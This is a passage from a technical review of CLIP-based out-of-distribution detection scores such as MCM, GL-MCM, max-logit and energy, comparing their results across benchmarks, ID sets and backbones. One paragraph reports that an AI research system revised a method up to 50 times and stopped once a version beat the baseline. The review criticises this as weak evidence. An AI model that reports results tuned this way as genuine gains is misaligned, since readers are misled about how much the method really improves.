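| COCO | 73.96 | 65.30 | 62.21 | 1 |
| VOC | 38.88 | 48.72 | 31.12 | 1 |

GL-MCM is best on all three, with gains over MCM of 7 to 12 points. Its COCO result is still poor, since it accepts more than six in ten OOD images. The local score beats MCM on COCO but not on VOC, although every ID image in both sets contains an unlisted object. Knowing that an image has several objects is therefore not enough to predict whether the global or local score will do better.

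Miyai and colleagues also compared which COCO images the two scores accept. They set the thresholds at 0.0178 for MCM and 0.0358 for GL-MCM so that both would accept about the same number of OOD images. MCM then accepted 3,247 of the 5,000 ID images, and GL-MCM accepted 3,817. Traffic lights gained most, rising from 279 accepted images to 412, followed by cats, dogs and bottles. Traffic lights are nearly always small objects in crowded street scenes, so one would expect these images to benefit.

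Under the approximation with 60 classes, reaching the MCM threshold takes a sharpness of about 0.07 for the whole image. For GL-MCM, the sharpness of the whole image and that of its sharpest patch must add up to about 0.15. An image with low whole-image sharpness can still reach the GL-MCM threshold if one patch is sharp enough.

The same advantage appears when the ID images contain several listed classes as well as unlisted ones. In a COCO test with such images, average FPR95 was 62.3% for MCM, 47.31% for the local score and 45.02% for GL-MCM.

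### Why patches help on ImageNet but fail alone

An earlier version of the paper used w = 1 everywhere and gave separate ImageNet-1k results for each OOD set:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 30.91 | 37.59 | 44.69 | 57.77 |
| Local score only | 49.19 | 73.65 | 79.14 | 92.39 |
| GL-MCM, w = 1 | 15.18 | 30.42 | 38.85 | 57.93 |

The local score performs worse than MCM on every set. Miyai and colleagues explain that when an object fills the picture, each patch shows only a piece of it. A patch of grey skin, for example, is weak evidence for "elephant" compared with the whole outline.

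Taking the maximum also gives an OOD image far more chances of an accidental match than it has under MCM, because with 196 patches and 1,000 classes, the local score is the best of 196,000 patch-class pairs. Zhou and colleagues had a related problem in segmentation, where most classes on a long list are absent from any one image and act as distractors. They removed classes that no patch matched confidently. This isn't safe in OOD detection, because the image may not contain any of the listed classes.

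The prompt also fits patches badly. "A photo of a dog" describes a whole picture, and *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching for Few Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Fang and Xue, 2026) argues that the resulting concept vector is a poor prototype for a patch.

Adding such a weak score can still halve FPR95, as it does on iNaturalist, if the two scores make different mistakes. Miyai and colleagues note that even ImageNet photographs often contain objects outside the class list, such as people. Such an ID image can have a low MCM score but one very clear patch.

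The AUROC results support this reading. At w = 1, the average AUROC rises only from 90.77% to 90.83%, while FPR95 falls by about seven points. The patches therefore probably help mainly by raising the scores of the lowest-scoring ID images, which determine FPR95, and hardly improve the ranking elsewhere.

### Textures gains nothing

On Textures, GL-MCM leaves FPR95 unchanged but lowers AUROC from 86.11% to 83.63%. The local score alone accepts 92.39% of these images, close to the 95% that a random score would accept.

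A surface pattern fills the picture, so there is no small object to isolate in a patch. Each of the 196 patches is another chance for the pattern to resemble part of a listed class, such as fur, scales or woven cloth. *Local-Prompt* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes Textures as a dataset whose information is mainly global. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) illustrates this kind of error with heat maps made by scoring small crops. In its examples, crops of plants and textures look enough like ID classes that older detectors, including MCM, accept the whole image as ID.

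Chen and colleagues split ImageNet into its first 500 classes, mostly natural, and its last 500, mostly man-made. GL-MCM raised FPR95 on Textures from 20.46% to 27.91% when the natural half was ID, but lowered it from 64.06% to 60.95% when the man-made half was ID. This fits the idea that close-ups of patterns get mistaken for animals, though Chen and colleagues didn't test it. GL-MCM also lowered FPR95 on Textures, by roughly ten points, when only the 14 VOC classes were ID.

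### Other ways to combine the two parts

Miyai and colleagues tried several alternatives to the sum of two softmax scores. The figures are average FPR95.

| Score | ImageNet-1k | COCO | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GL-MCM | 35.25 | 62.21 | 31.12 |
| MCM plus class-averaged patch score | 33.62 | 63.62 | 37.94 |
| Larger of the global and local scores | 51.5 | 63.38 | 47.30 |
| Sum of the largest raw cosines | 53.1 | 90.86 | 55.16 |

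When the larger of the two scores is used, a single misleading patch can cause an image to be classified as in-distribution, however poor its global match. On COCO and VOC, this method performs within two points of the local score alone, which suggests that the best patch usually scores higher than the whole image.

The shared offset in raw cosines is probably even more harmful with patches, because the maximum can pick out whichever patch has high cosines to everything. Adding patches does still seem to help raw cosines on ImageNet, where the max-logit score alone had an FPR95 of 69.08%. (The VOC figure for raw cosines is identical to the one listed for an entropy score, in AUROC as well, so one of the two is probably a copying error.)

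The class-averaged score assigns each patch to its best class, averages the softmax scores of the patches assigned to each class, and takes the highest average. It beats GL-MCM by 1.6 points on ImageNet but loses by almost seven on VOC, as would be expected if averaging suits objects that cover many patches. Miyai and colleagues preferred the maximum partly because it is easier to implement.

Temperature matters for patches as it does for whole images. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 for the patches raised FPR95 on ImageNet from 35.25% to 50.72%. Part of this increase may come from a difference in scale between the global and local scores. With 1,000 classes, MCM at τ = 1 varies by only about 0.0002 between images, while a softmax at τ = 0.01 can take almost any value up to 1. If the global part stayed at τ = 1, the local part would have decided nearly every ranking, even with w = 0.5.

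GL-MCM takes 31.53 ms per image, compared with 19.39 ms for MCM. Both need only one pass through the image encoder, but GL-MCM also compares every patch with every class name.

### What the weight w decides

Setting w = 0 gives MCM, and a very large w gives the local score. Results from the two versions of the paper allow a rough comparison on ImageNet-1k:

| w | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
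| 0 (MCM) | 42.74 | 90.77 |
| 0.5 | 35.25 | 91.51 |
| 1 | 35.47 | 90.83 |
| local score only | 73.59 | 73.73 |

(The separate results for w = 1 average 35.60%, slightly above the published 35.47%.) Halving the weight barely changes FPR95 and raises AUROC by 0.7 points, so the exact value doesn't seem to matter much there.

Miyai and colleagues chose w by image type, with the lower value for single-object photographs. This needs no OOD images but requires knowing what the ID images will look like. The rule is also coarse, because no single weight is best for both SUN and Textures in the earlier version's COCO results. The local score alone was better than GL-MCM on SUN (50.72% against 61.58%), while MCM alone was better on Textures (67.36% against 71.94%). *Local-Global Prompt Learning via Sparse Optimal Transport* (2026) reports a similar problem on EuroSAT satellite images, where simply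 adding the global score to a better local one made the result worse. It suggests weighting the two scores or switching between them.

The weight also depends on which images should count as ID, and benchmark results can't determine that. Miyai and colleagues count an image as ID if it contains any listed object, whatever else is in it. This definition suits a search for a rare class or for harmful content that must not be missed, but it works much less well for a system that acts on one label per image. If a machine of an unknown type fills the frame and a dog sits in the corner, accepting the image as "dog" may be worse than rejecting it.

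For a user who wants such images rejected, the 570 extra COCO images that GL-MCM accepts are errors. Every ID image in the COCO and VOC sets contains an unlisted object, so these tests favor a high w by design. Accepting an image because of one patch also doesn't determine its label, since GL-MCM yields both a global and a local class, and they can differ. Miyai and colleagues see this as a help to annotators, who can look at both, but an automatic classifier would need a rule for choosing between them.

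The "any listed object" rule also requires OOD images to contain none of the ID objects. A scene labelled only "park" may well contain a bench, which is one of the COCO ID classes, and a detector that correctly finds the bench would then be marked wrong.

### GL-MCM with few-shot prompts

GL-MCM does not depend on hand-written prompts, so it can use prompts learned from a few labelled images, as in CoOp. *LoCoOp* (2023) also uses patches during training. For each training image, it treats a patch as background if the image's true class is not among the patch's best-matching classes. It then trains the prompts so that background patches match all classes about equally.

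In *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) scored LoCoOp and their own method, GOOD, both ways on ImageNet-1k. GOOD keeps the trained model's logits close to those of zero-shot CLIP.

| Prompts | Labelled images per class | Average FPR95, MCM | Average FPR95, GL-MCM | Textures, MCM | Textures, GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 1 | 40.54 | 34.57 | 49.05 | 51.06 |
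| LoCoOp | 16 | 34.36 | 29.39 | 41.84 | 43.54 |
| GOOD | 1 | 38.34 | 31.22 | 49.77 | 49.15 |
| GOOD | 16 | 33.99 | 28.83 | 39.22 | 41.77 |

The patches lower the average by five to seven points, about as much as in the zero-shot case, and again do little or nothing for Textures. The patch score evidently still helps when the prompts are trained.

The evidence for CoOp is less direct. With 16 images per class, Li and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 41.49%, although the four values they list average 40.4%. Zeng and colleagues report an average of 30.67%. Neither group names the score used for CoOp in its table, but Li's results look like MCM and Zeng's like GL-MCM, because FPR95 on iNaturalist is 35.36% in the first and 14.60% in the second, while on Textures it is about 43% in both. If so, GL-MCM lowers average FPR95 by roughly ten points with CoOp prompts, though some of that difference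 may come from differences between the two training runs.

The choice of score affects comparisons between training methods. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) followed the original papers and tested CoOp with MCM but LoCoOp with GL-MCM. In Li and colleagues' results, this pairing would put LoCoOp 11 points ahead, with five of those points due to the score. In Zeng and colleagues' table, LoCoOp leads CoOp by only two points.

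### Beyond the single best patch

The most direct extension of GL-MCM replaces the best patch-class match with the average of the k best. Zeng and colleagues introduced this as regional MCM (R-MCM). Chen and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 33.57% for its zero-shot form on ImageNet-1k, two points better than GL-MCM at w = 1. The FPR95 on Textures was still no better, at 58.40%.

The full version of R-MCM keeps "a photo of a {class}" for the whole image and trains separate prompts for the patches, along with 300 negative prompts that represent unlisted content. GL-MCM's maximum over patches can find evidence for a listed class but ignores evidence against one. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an icebreaker, which resembles the ID class "ocean liner" as a whole and differs only in its deck equipment. That equipment can't lower the GL-MCM score, but in R-MCM the negative prompts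 in the softmax's denominator can reduce the score of the patches that show it. With four labelled images per class, this version of R-MCM had an average FPR95 of 27.66%.

Chen and colleagues add a third term, which applies the softmax across the patches instead of across the classes. For N patches it is the average of the k largest values of

(N/K) × exp(s_i(h)/τ) / [exp(s_i(1)/τ) + … + exp(s_i(N)/τ)]

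At τ = 1 each value is approximately 1/K + [s_i(h) − the average of s_i over all patches]/K. The new term measures how much higher s_i is in one patch than in the others, whereas the usual local score compares classes within one patch. A uniform texture should score low on the new term because its patches are alike, but an object that fills the frame might also score low.

Adding this term lowered average FPR95 from 26.8% to 22.0% with the same trained prompts and no negative prompts. With 16 labelled images per class, the complete method reached an average of 21.37%, and 33.82% on Textures, where LoCoOp had 42.28%. All these results use trained prompts, so they don't measure how much the term would add to zero-shot GL-MCM.

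Other recent work questions how far the patches can be trusted. In *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise methods like LoCoOp for relying too heavily on the similarity between patches and classes to separate foreground from background. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) adds that some foreground patches closely resemble other classes and can mislead training.

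In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) gave their AI research system the GL-MCM paper and code. The system proposed weighting patches by entropy so that one spurious patch could not dominate the maximum. This objection to the maximum is sensible, but any improvement the system found is weak evidence for the method, because it revised the method for up to 50 rounds and stopped when a version beat the baseline.

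## Which score wins on which benchmark?

With CLIP ViT-B/16, no score is best on every benchmark. GL-MCM usually has the lowest FPR95 when the ID classes are as varied as ImageNet's, and max-logit usually has the lowest when they are all birds, all pets or all dishes. Energy at τ = 1 is worse than guessing on ImageNet, but it beats GL-MCM and max-logit by a wide margin on satellite images and doodles.

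### Harder OOD images for ImageNet

Liang and colleagues compared four scores with ImageNet-1k as the ID set and three OOD sets that are harder than plants, scenes and textures. NINCO is hand-checked and also appears in OpenOOD v1.5. ImageNet-O contains natural photographs that tend to fool ImageNet classifiers, and ImageNet-OOD contains categories outside the 1,000 in ImageNet-1k. The columns for the three sets give FPR95.

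| Score | NINCO | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-OOD | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GL-MCM | 74.38 | 72.35 | 79.16 | 75.30 | 77.61 |
| Max-logit | 79.41 | 77.15 | 75.85 | 77.47 | 76.96 |
| MCM | 79.67 | 75.85 | 80.98 | 78.83 | 77.15 |
| Energy | 84.11 | 81.60 | 79.12 | 81.61 | 74.80 |

GL-MCM has the lowest average FPR95, but it still accepts three out of four OOD images.

The AUROC of 77.61% for GL-MCM differs from the published average. Liang and colleagues print 74.74%, which would put GL-MCM last, just below energy. But their AUROC values for the three sets are 76.03%, 79.50% and 77.31%, and these average 77.61%, which puts it first. (Their GL-MCM average for a third metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, doesn't match its columns either. The FPR95 average does.)

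Max-logit's small lead over MCM comes entirely from ImageNet-OOD. The two scores are within 0.3 points on NINCO, and MCM is slightly better on ImageNet-O. Energy also beats MCM on ImageNet-OOD, so the level of the match seems to be informative there. *ClusterMine* (2025) also reports a lower FPR95 for max-logit than for MCM on ImageNet-OOD, using a larger encoder.

With ImageNet-100 as the ID set, max-logit beats MCM on all three collections, and its average false positive rate is 46.68%, against 49.94% for MCM and 52.46% for energy. MCM has a slightly higher AUROC, at 90.35% against 90.10% for max-logit. Max-logit's advantage is therefore confined to the low-scoring ID images that determine the threshold.

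When Ming and colleagues used ImageNet-100 as ID and the iNaturalist plants as OOD, MCM's FPR95 was 22.6 points lower than max-logit's. On the harder images, with the same ID set and backbone, it was 3.3 points higher. Changing only the OOD images can therefore reverse the order of two scores.

This is probably because a plant image tends to match many ImageNet names moderately well, so subtracting its average cosine lowers its score a lot. A photograph of an unlisted animal or tool more often closely resembles one listed class. Its best match is then almost as far above its average as an ID image's is, so the subtraction helps much less.

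Swapping the ID and OOD sets can also change which score does better. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, Liang and colleagues found an FPR95 of 6.40% for MCM and 8.40% for max-logit. With the sets swapped, the FPR95 was 22.60% for MCM and 20.20% for max-logit.

### Seventeen ID sets

De la Jara and colleagues varied the ID set much more widely. They tested seven detectors (the five scores in the table below, the Mahalanobis score and NegLabel) on seventeen ID sets. For most ID sets, the OOD images came from the same five sources in OpenOOD v1.5, so any change in the detectors' ranking between those sets must come from the ID classes or images. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST have their own OOD suites. The CIFAR-100 suite, for example, includes CIFAR-10, house numbers and scenes.

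The table gives FPR95 for seven of the sets, from fixed samples of 2,400 ID and 1,500 OOD images.

| ID set | MSP | Max-logit | Energy (τ = 1) | MCM | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 |
| Oxford Pets | 34 | 0 | 22 | 8 | 11 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 |
| Quickdraw (doodles) | 97 | 40 | 16 | 97 | 96 |
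| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 |
| MNIST (digits) | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 |

The differences between scores are often huge, and the better score on one benchmark can be the worse one on another. On ImageNet, GL-MCM wrongly accepts 51% of the OOD images, compared with 75% for max-logit. On birds, GL-MCM accepts 47% and max-logit only 2%.

The scores can be compared fairly on sixteen of the seventeen sets. De la Jara and colleagues leave out DTD, a collection of textures, because it overlaps with the OOD images paired with it. Among the five scores in the table, GL-MCM has the lowest FPR95 on seven sets, max-logit on five and energy on two. GL-MCM ties for the lowest with max-logit on Food-101 and with MSP on Clipart. MCM is never the best of the five. It beats max-logit on eight sets and loses to it on the other eight.

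Max-logit has a better average than MCM over the sixteen sets (51.3% compared with 55.8%, where lower is better), but only because of Quickdraw and EuroSAT, where it leads by 57 and 37 points. Over the other fourteen, MCM's average is better by about 1.5 points.

Every detector has an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. The worst results are 98% for MSP and MCM on EuroSAT, 100% for max-logit on Infograph (a set of infographics), 100% for energy on Infograph and Clipart, and 96% for GL-MCM on Quickdraw. The other two detectors use more than the class names and the image. The Mahalanobis score, which needs ID images, reaches 96% on ImageNet-1k, and NegLabel, which needs WordNet, reaches 89% on CIFAR-100.

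Few of these reversals seem to be due to chance. De la Jara and colleagues later repeated the comparison on all the available images with three different models. In 33 of the 39 combinations of model and ID set, they estimated a probability of more than 95% that the winning score was really the best.

Even with good OOD detection, a classifier may not be useful. On MNIST, max-logit accepts only 24% of the OOD images, but zero-shot CLIP assigns the right digit to just 38.43% of the ID images, so most of the digits that pass the detector would get the wrong label.

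### When the average cosine helps

Most of these reversals can be explained by the level of an image's cosines (their average) and their sharpness (how far the highest stands above the rest). MCM uses only sharpness, while max-logit also includes the average. Max-logit should therefore do better when ID images have a higher average cosine than OOD images, and MCM should do better when the average is uninformative or misleading.

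The AUROC of energy at τ = 1 is a direct check because it measures almost exactly how well the average cosine alone separates ID from OOD images. The table below uses De la Jara and colleagues' results on all the available images and sorts the ID sets by that AUROC. They removed Textures from the OOD images that most of the ID sets share, so the table can include DTD as an ID set.

| ID set | AUROC of energy (τ = 1) | Max-logit FPR95 | MCM FPR95 |
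|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 95.9 | 57.2 | 99.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 95.0 | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| CUB-200 | 93.7 | 3.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST | 90.3 | 23.4 | 31.5 |
| Food-101 | 86.0 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| DTD | 78.6 | 64.5 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5 | 14.5 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.4 | 61.6 | 82.8 |
| Pascal VOC | 54.3 | 53.8 | 44.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | 50.0 | 44.8 | 34.8 |
| Caltech-101 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet-1k | 41.2 | 75.7 | 60.7 |
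| DomainNet, six styles | 38.9 | 87.6 | 90.3 |

Max-logit wins on all eight sets where the average cosine has an AUROC above 60%. MCM wins on four of the five sets below that, the exception being DomainNet. This pattern is good evidence for the explanation, but it can't be used to choose a score in advance because computing the AUROC requires OOD images.

DomainNet is an exception because its results are averaged across styles, and max-logit's large lead on doodles outweighs MCM's smaller leads on four other styles. The dataset shows the same list of classes in six styles. In the smaller samples, max-logit beats MCM by 57 points on doodles, while MCM is ahead by 9 to 13 points on each of clip art, paintings, sketches and infographics.

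The class names and OOD images are the same for all these styles, so comparing them shows the effect of the ID images' style. Energy has an FPR95 of 16% on the doodles and 99% or 100% on the other four styles, so the class names alone are evidently not enough to predict which score will work. Doodles must have a higher average cosine to the class names than the OOD photographs do, whereas paintings and infographics have a lower one. The prompt "a photo of a" may put paintings at a disadvantage, but it can't explain why doodles do so well.

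Sharpness fails most severely on EuroSAT. De la Jara and colleagues describe MCM as approaching chance there, because satellite images match none of CLIP's mostly photographic concepts clearly. In the full results, MCM's AUROC is 20.2%, considerably worse than chance, so it ranks a random OOD photograph above a random satellite image about four times out of five. It also accepts 100.0% of the iNaturalist plants as in-distribution. EuroSAT's classes include forest, pasture and herbaceous vegetation, and a close-up of a plant may well match one of these names more sharply than a satellite image does.

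GL-MCM has the same weakness because it adds a second sharpness term. On EuroSAT, its FPR95 in the full results is 93.1%. On birds, adding the local patch score raises FPR95 from 26.1% with MCM alone to 49.1%. A patch of an OOD photograph could easily resemble one species name slightly more than the others, and the local score, like MCM, doesn't measure how weak that match is in absolute terms.

### A bird and a street scene

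MCM can fail on fine-grained classes. Suppose a task lists five species of bird. A photograph of one of them matches all five names well because the species look alike. A street scene matches all five badly, but one name happens to fit slightly better than the rest. The cosines below are invented.

| | Bird (ID) | Street scene (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| cosines | 0.33, 0.32, 0.32, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.20, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16, 0.16 |
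| average cosine | 0.318 | 0.172 |
| sharpness | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| max-logit score | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| energy at τ = 1 | 1.927 | 1.782 |
| softmax at τ = 1 (MCM) | 0.2024 | 0.2057 |
| softmax at τ = 0.01 (MSP) | 0.498 | 0.880 |

Even the worst name for the bird fits it far better than the best name fits the street, so max-logit and energy both score the bird higher. Any max-logit threshold between 0.20 and 0.33 separates the two images. MCM scores the street higher, so any threshold λ low enough to accept the bird also accepts the street.

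MSP also wrongly scores the street above the bird, by a much larger margin. At native scale, names close to the bird's best match take half of the probability, while the street's best name keeps 88% of it. The three scores rank in the same order on CUB-200, where FPR95 ranges from 2% for max-logit to 77% for MSP.

Max-logit would probably struggle, though, to reject birds of unlisted species. Suppose a picture of a sixth species, missing from the list, has cosines of 0.32, 0.31, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.30 with the five listed ones. Its max-logit score of 0.32 is only 0.01 below that of the listed bird, so a threshold strict enough to reject it would probably reject many listed birds as well. High cosines indicate that the picture shows a bird, but hardly which species. The 2% on CUB-200 therefore mostly measures how well max-logit rejects pictures of other things, and is little evidence of how well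 it rejects unlisted species.

MCM's FPR95 on CUB-200 also depends heavily on the source of the OOD images. It is 10.5% on the iNaturalist plants, 16.9% on OpenImage-O, 29.9% on NINCO and 47.2% on SSB-hard. The last two sources contain many animals and objects, which are more likely than plants to resemble a particular bird.

### Maximum similarity after fine-tuning

Ming and Li found a similar division between fine-grained and varied ID sets that persists after training. They compared MCM with the max-logit score, which they call "maximum similarity", on the four OOD sets of the older ImageNet suite. The table gives average FPR95 for zero-shot CLIP and for CoOp with 16 labelled images per class.

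| ID set | Max-logit, zero-shot | MCM, zero-shot | Max-logit, CoOp | MCM, CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 1.24 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 2.71 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.07 | 3.02 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Caltech-101 | 37.96 | 15.28 | 8.35 | 6.41 |

On the three fine-grained sets, maximum similarity beats MCM both before and after training. Every figure is below about 3%, so Ming and Li's description of the two scores as on par is fair in absolute terms. But the relative difference can be large. With CoOp on Food-101, MCM makes more than seven times as many errors as maximum similarity.

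On Caltech-101, whose 101 classes cover many kinds of object, MCM is better both before and after training, but training shrinks its lead from 23 points to two. CoCoOp, a version of CoOp that adapts the learned prompt to each image, narrows the gap to less than a point (5.94% for maximum similarity and 5.02% for MCM). On ImageNet-1k, MCM leads by 7.44 points after prompt learning, compared with 26 points in Ming and colleagues' zero-shot results.

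Training probably narrows the gap because it makes the largest cosine itself better at separating ID from OOD images. Ming and Li converted each image's largest cosine to an angle and compared the averages before and after training. CoOp and CoCoOp reduced the angle between ID images and their nearest concept vector and increased it for OOD images, though only by a few degrees. Both methods keep CLIP's image encoder frozen, so only the concept vectors moved.

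CoOp also improves detection with the energy score. On Caltech-101, the FPR95 of an energy score computed from the cosines fell from 58.61% with zero-shot CLIP to 10.46% with CoOp. With MSP, CoOp lowered FPR95 only on Oxford Pets, from 28.00% to 15.64%, and raised it on the other three sets, for example from 14.07% to 23.23% on Food-101.

The OOD images in these experiments were plants, scenes and textures, which are easy to distinguish from dishes or cars. On ImageNet-O, with ImageNet-1k as ID, CoOp's FPR95 was much higher, at 61.50% with MCM and 70.75% with maximum similarity. The strong results for maximum similarity after fine-tuning are therefore for fine-grained tasks with unrelated OOD images, and there is less reason to expect them elsewhere.

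### Overlap between ID and OOD images

Benchmarks can rank scores reliably only if their OOD images are OOD, and some are not. De la Jara and colleagues confirmed one duplicate, a picture filed under "igloo" in Places that also appears in ImageNet's validation set. Both files contain the same 600 × 480 photograph, with small encoding differences, and 72.9% of their colour values are identical. A detector will give the two copies almost the same score. If it accepts both, the Places copy counts as an error, and if it rejects both, the ImageNet copy does.

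One photograph has no noticeable effect on an average, but more widespread overlap would. Suppose 5% of the images in an OOD set showed ID classes, and a detector accepted these at the same 95% rate as other ID images. A perfect detector would then have a recorded FPR95 of 4.75% instead of 0%, and a detector that wrongly accepted 40% of the true OOD images would have one of 42.75% instead of 40%. The effect is proportionally much larger for good detectors. *In or Out?* found that many detectors work better than previously thought, because some of their supposed errors were correct decisions on such images.

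Overlap could also change the ranking, because it may affect some scores more than others. GL-MCM can accept an image because of one small object, so it would be marked wrong more often than MCM on OOD photographs with unlabelled ID objects in the background.

De la Jara and colleagues also tested how visually similar the older suite's OOD images are to ImageNet. They split ImageNet's validation images into a gallery and a test group, each with 25,000 images, 25 per class. For every test image, and for 5,000 images from each OOD source, they computed the highest cosine similarity to any gallery image, using only CLIP's image embeddings. They set a threshold that 95% of the ImageNet test images passed. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the OOD images also passed, depending on the source.

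The 93.7–99.3% figures are in effect the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour detector, which is no better than a random score. They aren't contamination rates, and De la Jara and colleagues say explicitly that the test doesn't estimate how common duplicates are. The threshold depends on the 5% of ImageNet images that are least like anything in the gallery, and almost any ordinary photograph can be closer to the gallery than those. On the same four sources, MCM accepts between 31% and 58% of the OOD images, so the class names separate ImageNet from OOD images far better than visual similarity does. The test mainly shows that "far-OOD" describes the labels, and the pictures needn't look different.

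The audit's OOD sets also overlap with its ID classes. De la Jara and colleagues reused OOD sources made for ImageNet with other ID sets. They had no complete mapping between the sources' labels and each new class list, so they couldn't remove images that showed a listed class. They describe these rows as stress tests, not strict tests of new categories.

How much this overlap matters varies by ID set. For birds and pets, the results limit how much overlap there can be. Images of listed bird species in the OOD sources should pass a max-logit threshold about as often as other images of listed species, but only 3.0% of the OOD images passed it on average. Listed species can therefore make up only a few percent of the OOD images, too few to explain a 23-point gap between MCM and max-logit.

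The results for Pascal VOC are less clear, because its classes are common things such as dogs, boats and cars, which also appear in general photo collections. With VOC as the ID dataset, MCM's FPR95 is 12.7% on the iNaturalist plants but 76.8% on SSB-hard. Some of the accepted SSB-hard images may show listed objects, and others may show similar ones, such as an unlisted vehicle. The published figures don't separate these cases. The poor results on clip art and paintings are also hard to interpret, because the ID images differ from the OOD images in style as well as in category.

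The labels "near" and "far" don't carry over between ID sets either. With CIFAR-100 as ID, MCM accepts 88.7% of the supposedly near CIFAR-10 images but 97.8% of the supposedly far scenes from Places. Averaged over the audit's thirteen groups of ID images, max-logit's FPR95 on the near sources is 43.2%, much lower than GL-MCM's 54.9% and MCM's 58.4%. On the far sources, GL-MCM has the lowest FPR95 at 36.2%, followed by MCM at 39.4% and max-logit at 39.9%. This seems to agree with Liang and colleagues' finding that MCM loses its advantage on harder images. But part of the agreement may be accidental, because SSB-hard and NINCO count as near even when the ID images are satellite images or doodles, for which "near" has little meaning.

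### Why figures from different suites don't compare

The choice of OOD images affects average FPR95 at least as much as the choice of score. The next table gives MCM's FPR95 on different OOD images with the same backbone. The figures for the older suite come from Ming and colleagues, except those for Caltech-101, which come from Ming and Li.

| ID set | Older suite | OpenOOD v1.5 sources | NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD |
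|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.7 | 60.7 | 78.8 |
| CUB-200 | 7.1 | 26.1 | – |
| Caltech-101 | 15.3 | 37.5 | – |
| Food-101 | 1.9 | 8.6 | – |
| Oxford Pets | 1.7 | 7.5 | – |

A new method with an average FPR95 of 50% would clearly improve on MCM on the OpenOOD v1.5 sources but do worse than MCM on the older suite. The averages differ because OpenOOD v1.5 replaces the older suite's two sets of scenes with OpenImage-O and two near-OOD sets. Results on individual sources are much more stable across papers. With ImageNet-1k as ID, De la Jara and colleagues found an FPR95 of 31.9% on iNaturalist and 59.5% on Textures, both within two points of the 2022 figures. On NINCO they found 79.9%, and Liang and colleagues found 79.67%.

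Even so, results on the same datasets can differ between papers. With Oxford Pets as ID and the four OOD sets of the older suite, Ming and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 1.70% for MCM, but Ming and Li found 3.02% with the same encoder. Most of the difference comes from the iNaturalist plants, where the figures are 2.85% and 6.17%. With Food-101 as ID, the two averages are 1.86% and 3.03%. The set-ups presumably differ in some detail.

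The wording of the prompts is one possible cause. In 2025, Lee and colleagues replaced the ID prompts with synonyms and paraphrases. AUROC tended to fall as the text embeddings moved further from the original ones, with a correlation of about −0.42. Common kinds of image noise and blur mostly had a smaller effect. Their experiments used a score with extra prompts for unlisted content, so the size of the effect may differ for MCM.

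That score is also easy to mistake for MCM in a table. Lee and colleagues list an average FPR95 of 32.87% for "CLIP-ViT-B/16" on the older ImageNet suite, ten points lower than MCM's with the same encoder. The row names only the model, but the score uses as many OOD prompts as ID prompts.

A paper's overall winner can depend on how it weights the ID sets. De la Jara and colleagues average the same detectors' results in several ways. When ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST count equally, GL-MCM has the lowest FPR95 of the name-based scores, at 38.1%, followed by max-logit at 40.2% and MCM at 42.6%. When all thirteen groups of ID images count equally, max-logit comes first at 41.3%, ahead of GL-MCM at 44.8% and MCM at 48.2%. Without MNIST in the first average, GL-MCM still leads at 41.5%, and MCM and max-logit nearly tie at 48.5% and 48.6%.

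## Do the rankings hold on other backbones?

Nearly all the comparisons so far used CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder. Changing the backbone (the pretrained model that supplies the embeddings) could affect both how well each score performs and which score performs best. The two effects need separate checks, because a backbone that improves every score can still reverse their order.

### MCM on larger models and on ResNets

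The table gives MCM's results with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset and the older suite's OOD sets. The OOD columns show FPR95. The ResNets are convolutional networks, and RN50x4 is an enlarged ResNet-50 with 178 million parameters, compared with 150 million for CLIP B/16. The ResNet-50 results come from *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a version of the paper that introduced the GL-MCM score, and the rest come from Ming and colleagues.

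| Image encoder | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 28.38 | 29.00 | 35.42 | 59.88 | 38.17 | 91.49 |
| ViT-B/16 | 30.91 | 37.59 | 44.69 | 57.77 | 42.74 | 90.77 |
| RN50x4 | 44.51 | 35.11 | 43.74 | 57.73 | 45.27 | 89.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.98 | 46.09 | 60.56 | 60.00 | 49.66 | 89.00 |

The larger transformer lowers average FPR95 by 4.6 points and raises ImageNet-1k accuracy from 67.01% to 73.28%. Ming and colleagues conclude that larger models have better representations, which help with both tasks. But nearly all of the drop in FPR95 comes from the two scene datasets. On Textures, which contains close-ups of surfaces, the larger model is slightly worse, with FPR95 rising from 57.77% to 59.88% and AUROC falling from 86.11% to 84.88%.

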